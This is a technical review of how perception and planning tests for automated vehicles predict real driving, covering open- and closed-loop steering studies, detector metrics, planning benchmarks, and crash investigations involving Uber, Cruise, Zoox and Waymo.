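A failure was a mean error above 2.5° in the open-loop test and a distance of about 1 metre or more in the closed-loop test.

| Network | Passed both | Failed only open loop | Failed only closed loop | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 1 | 40 | 36 |
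| Chauffeur | 18 | 0 | 57 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 1 | 53 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 45.5% of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed the open-loop test but left the middle of the lane when it was steering. In the other two, it failed only the open-loop test. Both cases were close to both limits, and Ul Haq and colleagues think the car would also have failed when the network was steering on a longer road.

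Open-loop failure reliably predicted closed-loop failure, which occurred in 74 of 76 such cases. An open-loop pass was little evidence of closed-loop success, since the networks still failed 77% of closed-loop runs after passing the open-loop test, compared with 83% of all closed-loop runs.

That 83% is also a weakness of the study. These networks could not drive in most of the scenarios, which included rain, snow and fog that they had never seen in training, so the results may not apply to a system that fails once in thousands of drives.

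Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which open-loop testing would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting agreement between the two tests was right only 71% of the time. They could predict disagreement much better, since Autumn's two results differed in about 95% of cases on curved roads. They expect open-loop testing to be enough for a system that only warns the driver, because its output does not move the car.

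### Accumulated errors and the choice of limits

Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the disagreements to small errors that add up. In one run, the steering error stayed below 1° in every image of the open-loop test, but in the closed loop the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. Such a drift cannot develop in an open-loop test.

The number of disagreements also depends on the two limits. To make them comparable, Ul Haq and colleagues calculated the steering error that would move a car 1 metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. The car travels 22.5 metres in that time, so a straight path ending 1 metre to the side is 2.5° off course.

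But a steering error bends the car's path, so its heading error keeps growing. If the angles are those of the front wheels, as their range of 25° each way suggests, a constant error of 2.5° would move a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase about 4 metres sideways over that distance, and an error of 0.6° would move it 1 metre. If so, the open-loop limit was about four times too lenient, and some of the "accumulation" is what a constant error of just under 1° would produce.

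Ul Haq and colleagues report that a limit of 1.25° changes the counts but not the conclusion. They also found that the rank correlation between steering error and distance from the centre, which does not depend on any limit, was below 0.5 for all three networks. A stricter limit would catch more failures, but the open-loop test would still not separate bad runs from good ones well.

### A replication with a small physical car

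Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated an earlier version of this experiment and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They objected to two parts of the method.

One objection is that averaging over a whole run can hide a short period of large error. Suppose the steering error is 1° for the first 27 seconds of a 30-second run and 8° for the last 3, when the car leaves the road. The mean error is 1.7°, so the run passes a test that allows a mean error of up to 2.5°.

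They also object to the labels. The simulator's driver and the network follow different paths, so the images differ. The steering angle that suits a car in the middle of the lane is the wrong label for a car already drifting out of it.

Stocco and colleagues trained the steering models Autumn and Chauffeur for a radio-controlled car on an 11-metre indoor track and for a simulated copy of it. To provoke failures, they added fog, blur, noise and other disturbances to the camera images. They scored only the last three seconds (63 images) before the car left the road. As the label for each image, they used the human driver's steering angle from the most similar training image taken on the same part of the track.

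| Setting | Network | Failures with a high steering error | Failure-free cases with a low steering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Autumn | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Simulation | Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Physical car | Autumn | 16 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Physical car | Chauffeur | 16 of 18 | 13 of 18 |

The two kinds of test agreed in 94% and 100% of the simulated cases, and in 83% and 81% of the physical ones. For Chauffeur on the physical car, the paper's text gives 86% agreement and no missed failures, but its table lists two missed failures. When Stocco and colleagues went back to averaging over whole runs and used a human's reference lap as the label, the open-loop test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 simulated failures and 9 of Chauffeur's. They changed the time window and the labels together, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

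The false alarms on the physical car mostly came from differences in driving style. In one right-hand bend, the human steered by about 10° and the network by 16°, and both took the bend safely. For each network and setting, all 18 failure-free cases come from a single lap, so they are weaker evidence than 18 cases from separate laps would be.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies addressed different questions. Stocco and colleagues found that large steering errors usually come just before a failure. But to choose which images to examine, they had to know when the car left the road, which they could learn only by letting the network drive. A tester who has only a recording can't choose images this way.

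Frame-level error also depends on how the car was driven when the images were recorded. Suppose a network lets the car drift 0.8 metres to the right and keeps steering straight ahead when it should steer 4° to the left. Its error on that image is 4°. In a careful driver's recording, the car is in the middle of the lane at the same spot and the correct angle is 0°, so the network's error is 0°. Ul Haq and colleagues scored images from a car that never drifted, whereas Stocco and colleagues scored off-centre images, with labels from training data that included deliberate recoveries from near the edge of the track.

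The two results are therefore compatible. A steering network makes large errors when it fails, but often on images the car sees only because the network has already steered it off course. Earlier evidence fits this explanation. According to Ul Haq and colleagues, the 2018 study *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* found only a weak correlation between open-loop error and driving performance. The correlation became stronger when the researchers added images from cameras turned 30° to each side, which show roughly what a car sees when it is pointing the wrong way.

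Ul Haq and colleagues' result is more relevant to a developer deciding whether a recorded test set can replace closed-loop tests. Stocco and colleagues' method is more useful after a failure, for finding out whether the network caused it. The method could become a way to predict failures if testers scored the worst three seconds of every recorded run, including runs that ended without a failure. That would probably raise more false alarms, and the replication does not test it.

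Neither study provides much evidence about object detection. A steering network's output controls the steering directly, so every error moves the car a little. A tracker and planner can compensate for some detection errors, so detection errors, at least brief ones, may matter less than steering errors that occur equally often.

### Stop signs that detectors missed

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much detection error a tracker and planner can tolerate. They altered real stop signs using methods that earlier researchers had designed to make detectors miss the signs. They filmed each sign from the road at distances of 45 to 4 metres, divided those distances into nine ranges, and measured how often a detector found the sign in each.

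They then ran a simulated car with a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from openpilot. The simulator supplied the sign's true position as the detection, and the researchers randomly deleted it at the rate they had measured for that distance. They made 10 runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h).

Across five combinations of detector and alteration, the average share of missed detections ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, but the car did not cross the stop line in any run.

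Part of the explanation is that the average gives equal weight to all distances, including those where a miss makes no difference. YOLO v2, the detector with the 71.2% failure rate, never found even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. The same calculation would have given it a 66% failure rate for the unaltered sign. The detector with the 5.2% rate had all its misses between 40 and 45 metres. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Another detector, YOLO v3, still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker was tracking the sign in time.

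The random deletion explains the rest and is the main weakness of the experiment, because it makes each miss independent of the one before. At 30 mph and ten frames a second, the car spends about four frames between 15 and 20 metres from the sign. If the detector misses 9.6% of frames independently, it will miss the sign in all four about once in 12,000 approaches. If each miss lasted through the whole range, it would miss all four in about one approach in ten. An altered sign looks much the same from one frame to the next, so long runs of misses are quite likely. Wang and colleagues had filmed the signs, so they could have preserved at least some of this pattern by replaying the hits and misses in their filmed order.

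The number of runs is also small. Even if the car crossed the line in 10% of approaches, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing no violations in 30 runs. The experiment is good evidence that an average miss rate over all distances is a poor predictor of whether a car will stop, but much weaker evidence that the car would have stopped on a real road.

### Sixteen lidar detectors with one planner

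The most direct test of whether detection scores predict driving gave more favourable results. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) trained eight designs of lidar detector and saved each after 36 and 72 hours of training, giving 16 detectors. They put each detector into the same driving system, with the same tracker, planner and controller. The system got the lane position and traffic-light states directly from the simulator, so differences in driving had to come from the detectors or from chance.

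Schreier and colleagues used each of the 16 detectors in a vehicle that drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres through dense traffic in CARLA. They recorded the number of collisions and the CARLA driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. They then correlated each detection score with these two results across the detectors. The table shows the absolute values of the correlations.

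| Score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average difference between plans | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision with heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Difference between the plans' end points | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Ordinary average precision predicted driving performance well, although it treats every object as equally important. When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight, the metric's correlation with collisions rose to 0.955, the highest in the study, but its correlation with the driving score fell. They explain that distance weighting favours cautious cars, which complete less of the route. This result supports weighting errors by danger when the aim is to predict collisions.

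The two planner-centric scores did worst at predicting collisions, even though they used the same planner that drove the car. They measure the distance between the plan based on the true objects and the plan based on the detections. Their poor performance is a reason for caution about planner-centric scores in general, but it does not directly test the score by Philion and colleagues, which is based on probabilities. Averaging may be part of the problem, since a single decisive difference between the plans barely changes an average over thousands of frames in which they agree.

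Sixteen detectors are too few to rank the scores reliably. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.852 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95, which includes every other correlation in that column. The true uncertainty is larger than this interval because detectors that share a design are not independent. The tests also used only one planner, and a different planner might depend on other features of the detections.

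A more serious limitation is that Schreier and colleagues calculated the detection scores on logs of the same closed-loop drives. If a detector led its car into a confusing situation, the frames from that situation counted towards its score. A developer would normally compare detectors on a fixed recording that none of them had produced, and the correlation could be lower on such a recording. The images used in the two steering studies differ in the same way.

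The high correlations are also consistent with the earlier examples of detectors with equal recall but very different gaps. All 16 detectors used lidar and the same tracker, and the planner received only objects tracked for four consecutive frames. Among detectors this similar, those with lower miss rates probably also have shorter gaps. Comparing a camera detector with a lidar detector might give a different result.

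If the correlation holds on independent recordings, frame-level scoring would save a lot of time. Scoring a detector took about four minutes, while driving the 36 routes took three days on one graphics card.

### Braking with one detector at several resolutions

A closed-loop comparison in *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that good results on recordings don't always carry over to driving. The comparison covered one camera detector run on images of different sizes and the paper's own method, which starts with a small image and then examines more closely only the places where an unseen object would change the braking decision.

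Each set-up's braking decisions on recorded drives from three datasets were compared with those required by the human labels. An episode is an unbroken stretch of frames that require braking. Recall is the share of episodes in which the system brakes at least once, and precision falls when the system brakes without need.

The closed-loop test used 155 Bench2Drive routes in CARLA that require braking for a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian. Each set-up was run three times on every route, for a total of 465 runs. A separate program steered, so perception affected only the braking.

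| Image width | Recordings: recall | Recordings: precision | Closed loop: missed episodes per run | Closed loop: needless hard braking per run | Runs with a preventable collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 pixels | 72.6% | 23.9% | 0.44 | 4.25 | 7 |
| 512 pixels | 64.8% | 52.3% | 0.35 | 3.90 | 8 |
| 960 pixels | 67.9% | 55.1% | 0.33 | 3.97 | 5 |
| Full size | 67.4% | 57.4% | 0.32 | 4.77 | 6 |
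| Selective method | 64.8% | 64.0% | 0.28 | 3.07 | 2 |

The selective method had the best precision on recordings and did best on all three closed-loop measures. The other recording results matched the closed-loop results less well. The 320-pixel images gave the highest recall on recordings but the most missed episodes in the closed loop. Full-size images had the second-best precision on recordings but caused the most needless hard braking.

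These reversals are suggestive but not conclusive, because the two tests used different software to estimate distance. On recordings, every set-up except the 320-pixel one used learned components to refine the estimates. Pham Cong and colleagues left these components out of the simulation because they had been trained on real images. The simulated images also differed from the photographs the detector was trained on. A fair comparison would use the same distance estimation in both tests.

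The collision counts are too small to rank most of the set-ups; only the difference between 8 and 2 collisions was statistically significant. Pham Cong and colleagues counted a collision as preventable only if the need to brake arose early enough and the car was not hit from the side or behind. They describe the experiment as a test of braking behaviour, not of safety.

Even so, an error count that takes the braking decision into account can far exceed the number of crashes. With 960-pixel images, the car missed about 153 required braking episodes in 465 runs but had only 5 preventable collisions, or about one for every 30 missed episodes. An episode could be short or call for only gentle braking, and the danger could pass when the other vehicle moved on.

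### Planning scores for eight driving systems

Researchers often score end-to-end systems on the planned path instead of the detections. For *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected results published through May 2026 to find out whether such scores predict closed-loop driving.

The traditional open-loop score is the distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took. A system can score well on it while hardly using its cameras. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 study that got leading results on nuScenes with a simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration. Staying close to the recorded path is easy when the car mostly continues its current motion.

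NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark from 2024, scores the likely consequences of a plan instead. It moves the car along its planned path for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for one scene is

collision factor × road factor × (5 × time-to-collision score + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

The collision factor falls to zero if the car causes a serious collision, and the road factor falls to zero if the car leaves the road. A safe and comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress gets a score of (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or 0.92. A plan that makes full progress but hits a pedestrian gets 0.

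Wang and colleagues found eight systems with both a NAVSIM score and a closed-loop driving score from Bench2Drive:

| System | NAVSIM score (open loop) | Bench2Drive driving score (closed loop) |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |

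The rank correlation is 0.90. For the traditional path error, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 over seven systems, which is not statistically significant. Their printed figures give −0.14, which is also not significant.

The eight systems show that the NAVSIM score and closed-loop driving are related, but they are too few to show how closely. A rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.55 to 0.98. The closed-loop test reversed the order of 3 of the 28 possible pairs, all among the 12 whose NAVSIM scores differed by 3 points or less. A developer could therefore trust a large difference in the score but not a small one. Many of the reported closed-loop scores also come from a single run, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the same system's score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

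The evidence against path error is weak. With only seven systems, the interval around the correlation of −0.14 runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive. Without the weakest system, the correlation would be +0.37. The comparison also used different closed-loop scoring rules, and only three of the seven systems appear in the table above. The NAVSIM score ranks those three correctly and path error ranks them in reverse, but three systems are too few to support a firm conclusion.

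Part of the 0.90 correlation could come from a common cause. The eight systems differ in network size, sensors and training data, and a newer system with a larger network may do better on any reasonable test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they computed the correlation across different designs and that it could be higher or lower within one design. They cite a 2025 Waymo report in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as one family of models grew, but this relationship did not hold between families.

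The closed-loop driving score also measures more than safety. Of the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress had the highest correlation with the driving score (0.83) and avoiding collisions had the lowest (0.45), although the systems' collision results differed by less than two points, which left little variation to correlate. SafeDrive had the best results for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but came fifth in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful because, under the scoring rules they describe for these eight systems, slow driving counts towards a separate efficiency figure.

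None of these are perception scores. A system could detect a pedestrian late and still score well because its planner was cautious. The study supports scoring an output by its consequences rather than by its distance from a reference. This may also apply to detection, but the study does not show that average precision predicts how a vehicle drives.

### Which scores predict which outcomes

The evidence supports using average precision or the nuScenes detection score to choose between clearly different lidar detectors for the same driving system. Distance-weighted scores seem to predict collisions better, although only one study supports this. For a particular manoeuvre, such as stopping at a sign, the useful measures are the detection rate over the last stretch before the car must brake and the length of any gaps in detection there, because an average over all distances can be almost unrelated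 to the outcome.

A steering network can reasonably be rejected for scoring badly on a recording, but a good score on images recorded by a careful driver is weak grounds for accepting it.

None of these studies supports converting a frame score into a crash rate. A correlation measures only whether two quantities rise and fall together, so the correlations in Schreier and colleagues' experiment would have been the same if every detector had caused ten times as many collisions. The two 2026 studies did not test their main results against crashes, since one compared image sizes by the braking decisions they led to and the other compared plans.

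### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would score detectors on recordings that none of them had influenced, then measure how the vehicle drives with each one. It would need perhaps 30 detectors, covering both cameras and lidar, and at least two planners. The researchers would choose the scores before the drives: average precision, a distance-weighted version, an effort-based score, a planner-centric score and the number of long gaps per hour. They would also calculate each score on the detectors' own drives, to find out how much of the correlation in the 2023 study came from scoring detectors this way.

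The set of detectors should include pairs with the same recall but different gap lengths, meaning the number of consecutive frames in which an object is missed. Similar detectors tend to improve in every respect together, which makes it hard to tell which property matters. Researchers could create more such pairs by deleting the same number of detections from one detector's output in two ways, once scattered across frames and once in consecutive blocks.

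Researchers would need many more runs than the existing studies used. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detector whose vehicle crashes in 2% of runs from one whose vehicle crashes in 1%, they would need about 2,300 runs with each detector. At the speed of Schreier and colleagues' tests, about two hours per route, that would take one graphics card more than six months per detector. Shorter routes and many cards running in parallel would make it feasible.

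If average precision predicted collisions even for the pairs with equal recall, there would be much less reason to run separate sequence-level tests. If the detectors with longer gaps in detection crashed more often, frame averages would be leaving out information that can still be measured from a recording. If the ranking of the detectors changed with the planner, no score that ignores the planner could predict driving in general.

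## What crash investigations show about perception failures over time

The experiments above start from a test score and measure how the vehicle then drives, whereas crash investigators start from a real-world collision and work back through the logged detections, predictions and commands. A few of their reports are detailed enough for a reader to judge which kind of test could have exposed the failure before the crash.

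### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h) with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

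| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar, as in all later rows) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
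| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a "goal" that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of following that lane, while an object classed as "other" got no goal. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions and, with no movement to work from, usually predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When the class stayed the same for a moment, the software could use her recent positions again, but the goal led it to predict that she would move along the lane instead of across it.

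The system therefore did not predict that the pedestrian would enter the car's path until she was already partly in it. The car was still 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and steady braking of about 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman to the right. By 1.2 seconds, the car could no longer avoid her that way, and the software classed the situation as an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

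### Perception faults, design choices and the operator

The perception fault was an unstable and wrong classification. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. By design, the software ignored her earlier positions after each change of class and assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Even without a goal, it could have used her measured speed to predict that she would cross if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

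Uber had also limited how the car could brake. It defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. If the car still could not avoid a collision within those limits after the one-second delay, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact speed.

When braking can increase by only 5 m/s³, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time that remained. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking at once, within this limit, would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. Under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber later adopted, it would have lowered the impact speed to about 23 mph. The delay by itself therefore made little difference to the impact speed, because the 5 m/s³ limit allowed so little braking in the time left.

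Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. Needless braking is dangerous. In a 2025 recall filing, the robotaxi company Zoox described a test car that wrongly anticipated a collision and braked hard, and a motorcycle then hit it from behind. NHTSA found that hard braking by Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries.

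Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it tested Volvo's braking logic and not its perception.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. She had looked down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, neither of which a perception test would have revealed.

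### Cruise and the articulated bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to the safety defect report Cruise filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car had detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. The software wrongly determined that the front section was still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed down.

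Such an error grows quickly. If a bus brakes at 2 m/s² and the software assumes a constant speed, the predicted position is 1 metre too far ahead after one second and 9 metres after three. The software here relied on an outdated observation, unlike in Tempe, where it had discarded observations it needed.

A software release introduced the fault ten weeks before the crash. Cruise reported no other collisions caused by it and installed a fix two days after the crash.

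### Cruise's October 2023 pedestrian crash

The published evidence on Cruise's second crash comes mainly from two reports that the company commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. The law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, does not assess the cars' safety. Koopman (2024) combined the two reports into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

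A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit a pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Cruise's software predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. It stopped tracking the pedestrian 2.0 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, and then classified and tracked her only intermittently.

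At 0.78 seconds, the pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead. The car was travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s), and immediate braking would have avoided hitting her. The braking command came about half a second later, after the car had covered two thirds of the distance. The software braked because it had detected occupied space ahead, not because it was tracking a pedestrian.

The car stopped with the woman underneath it, then moved off 0.05 seconds later to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying still. According to a news report in Carrier Management (2024), Exponent also found that the car had failed to detect the woman's location and was wrong about its own. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side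 camera throughout, but according to Koopman's timeline, the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

The recall corrected how Cruise's cars respond after a collision. Its description of the defect does not mention the broken track or the late braking, although NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether the cars were careful enough around pedestrians. Cruise had made a separate design choice to let the car move off without waiting for remote staff to look, and Koopman argues that it should have needed their approval.

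A similar loss of tracking occurred at another company, Zoox, 19 months later. An electric-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a car that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 m/s could stop detecting a person lying right next to it.

### Two prediction failures in 2025

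In April 2025 a Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the robotaxi's software could fail when a car edged out of a driveway and then stopped. The software could predict too confidently that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane, plan a path based on that prediction, and be unable to respond in time when the car remained stopped. Zoox found from simulation and analysis that this would happen only above 40 mph (64 km/h).

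Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The failure caused no collisions but led to 12 traffic citations. An older feature made the cars move if they were in the way of a bus. In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. The combination could fail even if neither the older feature nor the new prediction method was faulty by itself.

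### Which tests could have exposed the failures

Companies documented the results of two relevant tests, which the table marks. Every other entry is an inference from the published cause.

| Case | Frame-level test | Sequence-level test | Closed-loop scenario test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | wrong class, but few missed detections | repeated changes of class; replay of the crash data (documented) | late braking, if the run reproduced the changes of class |
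| Cruise, bus | probably nothing | wrong position of the hidden front section, if the test scored hidden objects | late braking, if the simulated bus could bend |
| Cruise, pedestrian | missed legs beside the car, if the test set had such images | broken track before impact | late braking and the pullover, if the run continued after the collision |
| Zoox, driveway | probably nothing | wrong predicted path, if the test scored predictions | collision above 40 mph (simulation documented) |
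| Waymo, school buses | probably nothing | changed predictions, but not necessarily worse ones | car drives on, if the run continued after it stopped |

In the Tempe crash, the detector's frame-level score would depend on whether the matching rule required the correct class. If it didn't, the detector would score well, because radar or lidar had detected the woman more than five seconds before impact. If it did, most of the outputs would be wrong, although "bicycle" might be correct under some labelling rules for a person pushing one.

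Even a sequence-level test could have missed the problem. According to the NTSB, the system tracked the woman until the crash, and only the path prediction ignored her earlier positions, so a tracking score based on positions and identity numbers might have been high. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' rule that an object must keep its class would have exposed the fault.

Uber later replayed the crash recording through its September 2018 software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber reported that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. A replay could therefore distinguish the corrected software from the version that crashed. But Uber already knew which recording to use, and the new version included other changes.

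A closed-loop simulation that gave the planner a perfect object list could have missed the Tempe failure, because the list would have labelled the woman a pedestrian throughout. To reproduce it, the tester would have had to simulate the sensors or inject the errors, as Piazzoni and colleagues did when they simulated a track loss based on a fatal 2018 crash.

To catch these failures, the tests would also have had to include the crash scenarios. Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so scenarios based on the same assumptions would probably have left them out. Cruise's staff used the words "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian in such a crash, which suggests they would not have thought to test it either.

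In all five cases, the system had detected the relevant person or vehicle before the failure. Only the October 2023 crash involved a clear loss of detection, and the other four depended on how the software predicted movement or intentions. These cases support testing over time, but measuring the longest detection gap would have revealed little in those four. A sequence-level test would need to compare predicted paths with what the road users did.

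### Selection and missing data

These cases do not show that frame-level failures are rare, because developers probably find and correct many detectors that miss obvious objects before releasing them. Crash reports therefore overrepresent the failures that companies' existing tests miss. They also leave out every drive in which the same fault did no harm, such as one where the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian who stayed on the pavement.

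A single crash is also weak evidence of how often such failures occur. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. At 95% confidence, one fatal crash in that distance is compatible with a true rate from one in 100,000 miles to one in 22 million. Even this range assumes that the software stayed the same, and it is based on a route that drew attention only because of the crash.

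Published perception data are scarce. The NTSB's table lists changes in classification, not the output for every frame, so nobody can calculate recall or gap lengths from it. Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre at Stanford Law School, points out that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted. The recall filings are short accounts by the manufacturers and contain no detection logs.

Some filings do not separate perception faults from planning faults. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that entered closed freeway construction zones, including seven that drove between cones on 18 May 2026. Waymo attributes this to the cars giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. A frame-level test could reveal the recognition failure but not the error in priorities.

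Waymo updated the software in June, but at least eight similar incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three more cars entered closed lanes a few days after a further update. Waymo then issued another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Without the perception logs, outsiders cannot tell whether the cars failed to recognise the closures again or recognised them and drove in anyway.

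## Whether scenario tests can support a safety claim alone

The crash investigations are a reason to test the whole vehicle over time, but they do not show that such tests are enough. A developer who relied on these tests alone would run the vehicle through many scenarios, count the crashes and compare the crash rate with the one in the safety claim. Critics object that severe crashes are too rare to count this way, that simulators differ from real roads, and that nobody can list every scenario. They also object that a pass or a fail reveals little about the perception model, and that the model may have changed by the time the tests end.

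### Clean runs and the 3/n rule

Suppose a vehicle completes *n* independent runs without a crash, and its true chance of crashing in each run is *p*. The probability of this clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A thousand clean runs therefore rule out only crash probabilities above about 0.3%. The same reasoning applies to hours of driving. At a rate of *r* crashes per hour, the chance of no crashes in T hours is e^(−rT), which gives an upper limit on *r* of about 3/T. To rule out a rate worse than the human baseline of one severe crash in 1.3 × 10⁵ hours, a car must drive 390,000 hours (3 × 1.3 × 10⁵) without a severe crash. If it has one, the requirement rises to about 617,000 hours.

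Even a car ten times safer than the baseline has only a 74% chance of passing this test, which requires 390,000 hours without a severe crash. A car exactly as safe as the baseline has a 5% chance.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the argument well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Traffic crashes in the United States then killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so showing with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, still give this as a reason why road tests cannot be enough.

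A fleet can now drive the required distance. Waymo analyzed its own crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to *Fortune* (November 2026), and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. But the 3/n rule assumes one unchanged system, and Waymo revised its software repeatedly over those miles. A company also collects such mileage only after it has put driverless cars on the road, so it cannot use the mileage to justify the first launch.

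Simulation makes 390,000 hours of testing practical, since a thousand computers running at real-time speed would complete them in 16 days. However, the result would be only as good as the simulator. The hours would also not be fully independent, because an error in the simulated rain affects every rainy run.

### Getting the same limit from fewer runs

Scenario tests save time by leaving out uneventful driving. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in 1,000 hours, and the developer accepts one crash per million hours from this scenario. That limit works out to one crash per 1,000 encounters, and 3,000 test runs without a crash would support it. Getting the same support from ordinary driving would take 3 million hours.

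This calculation assumes that the runs have the same mix of speeds, distances and weather as real encounters, and that the exposure estimate is right. A claim about all driving also has to cover other scenarios. With 50 kinds of encounter, each occurring once in 1,000 hours, a claim of at most one crash per million hours across the whole set would need a total of 150,000 runs without a crash.

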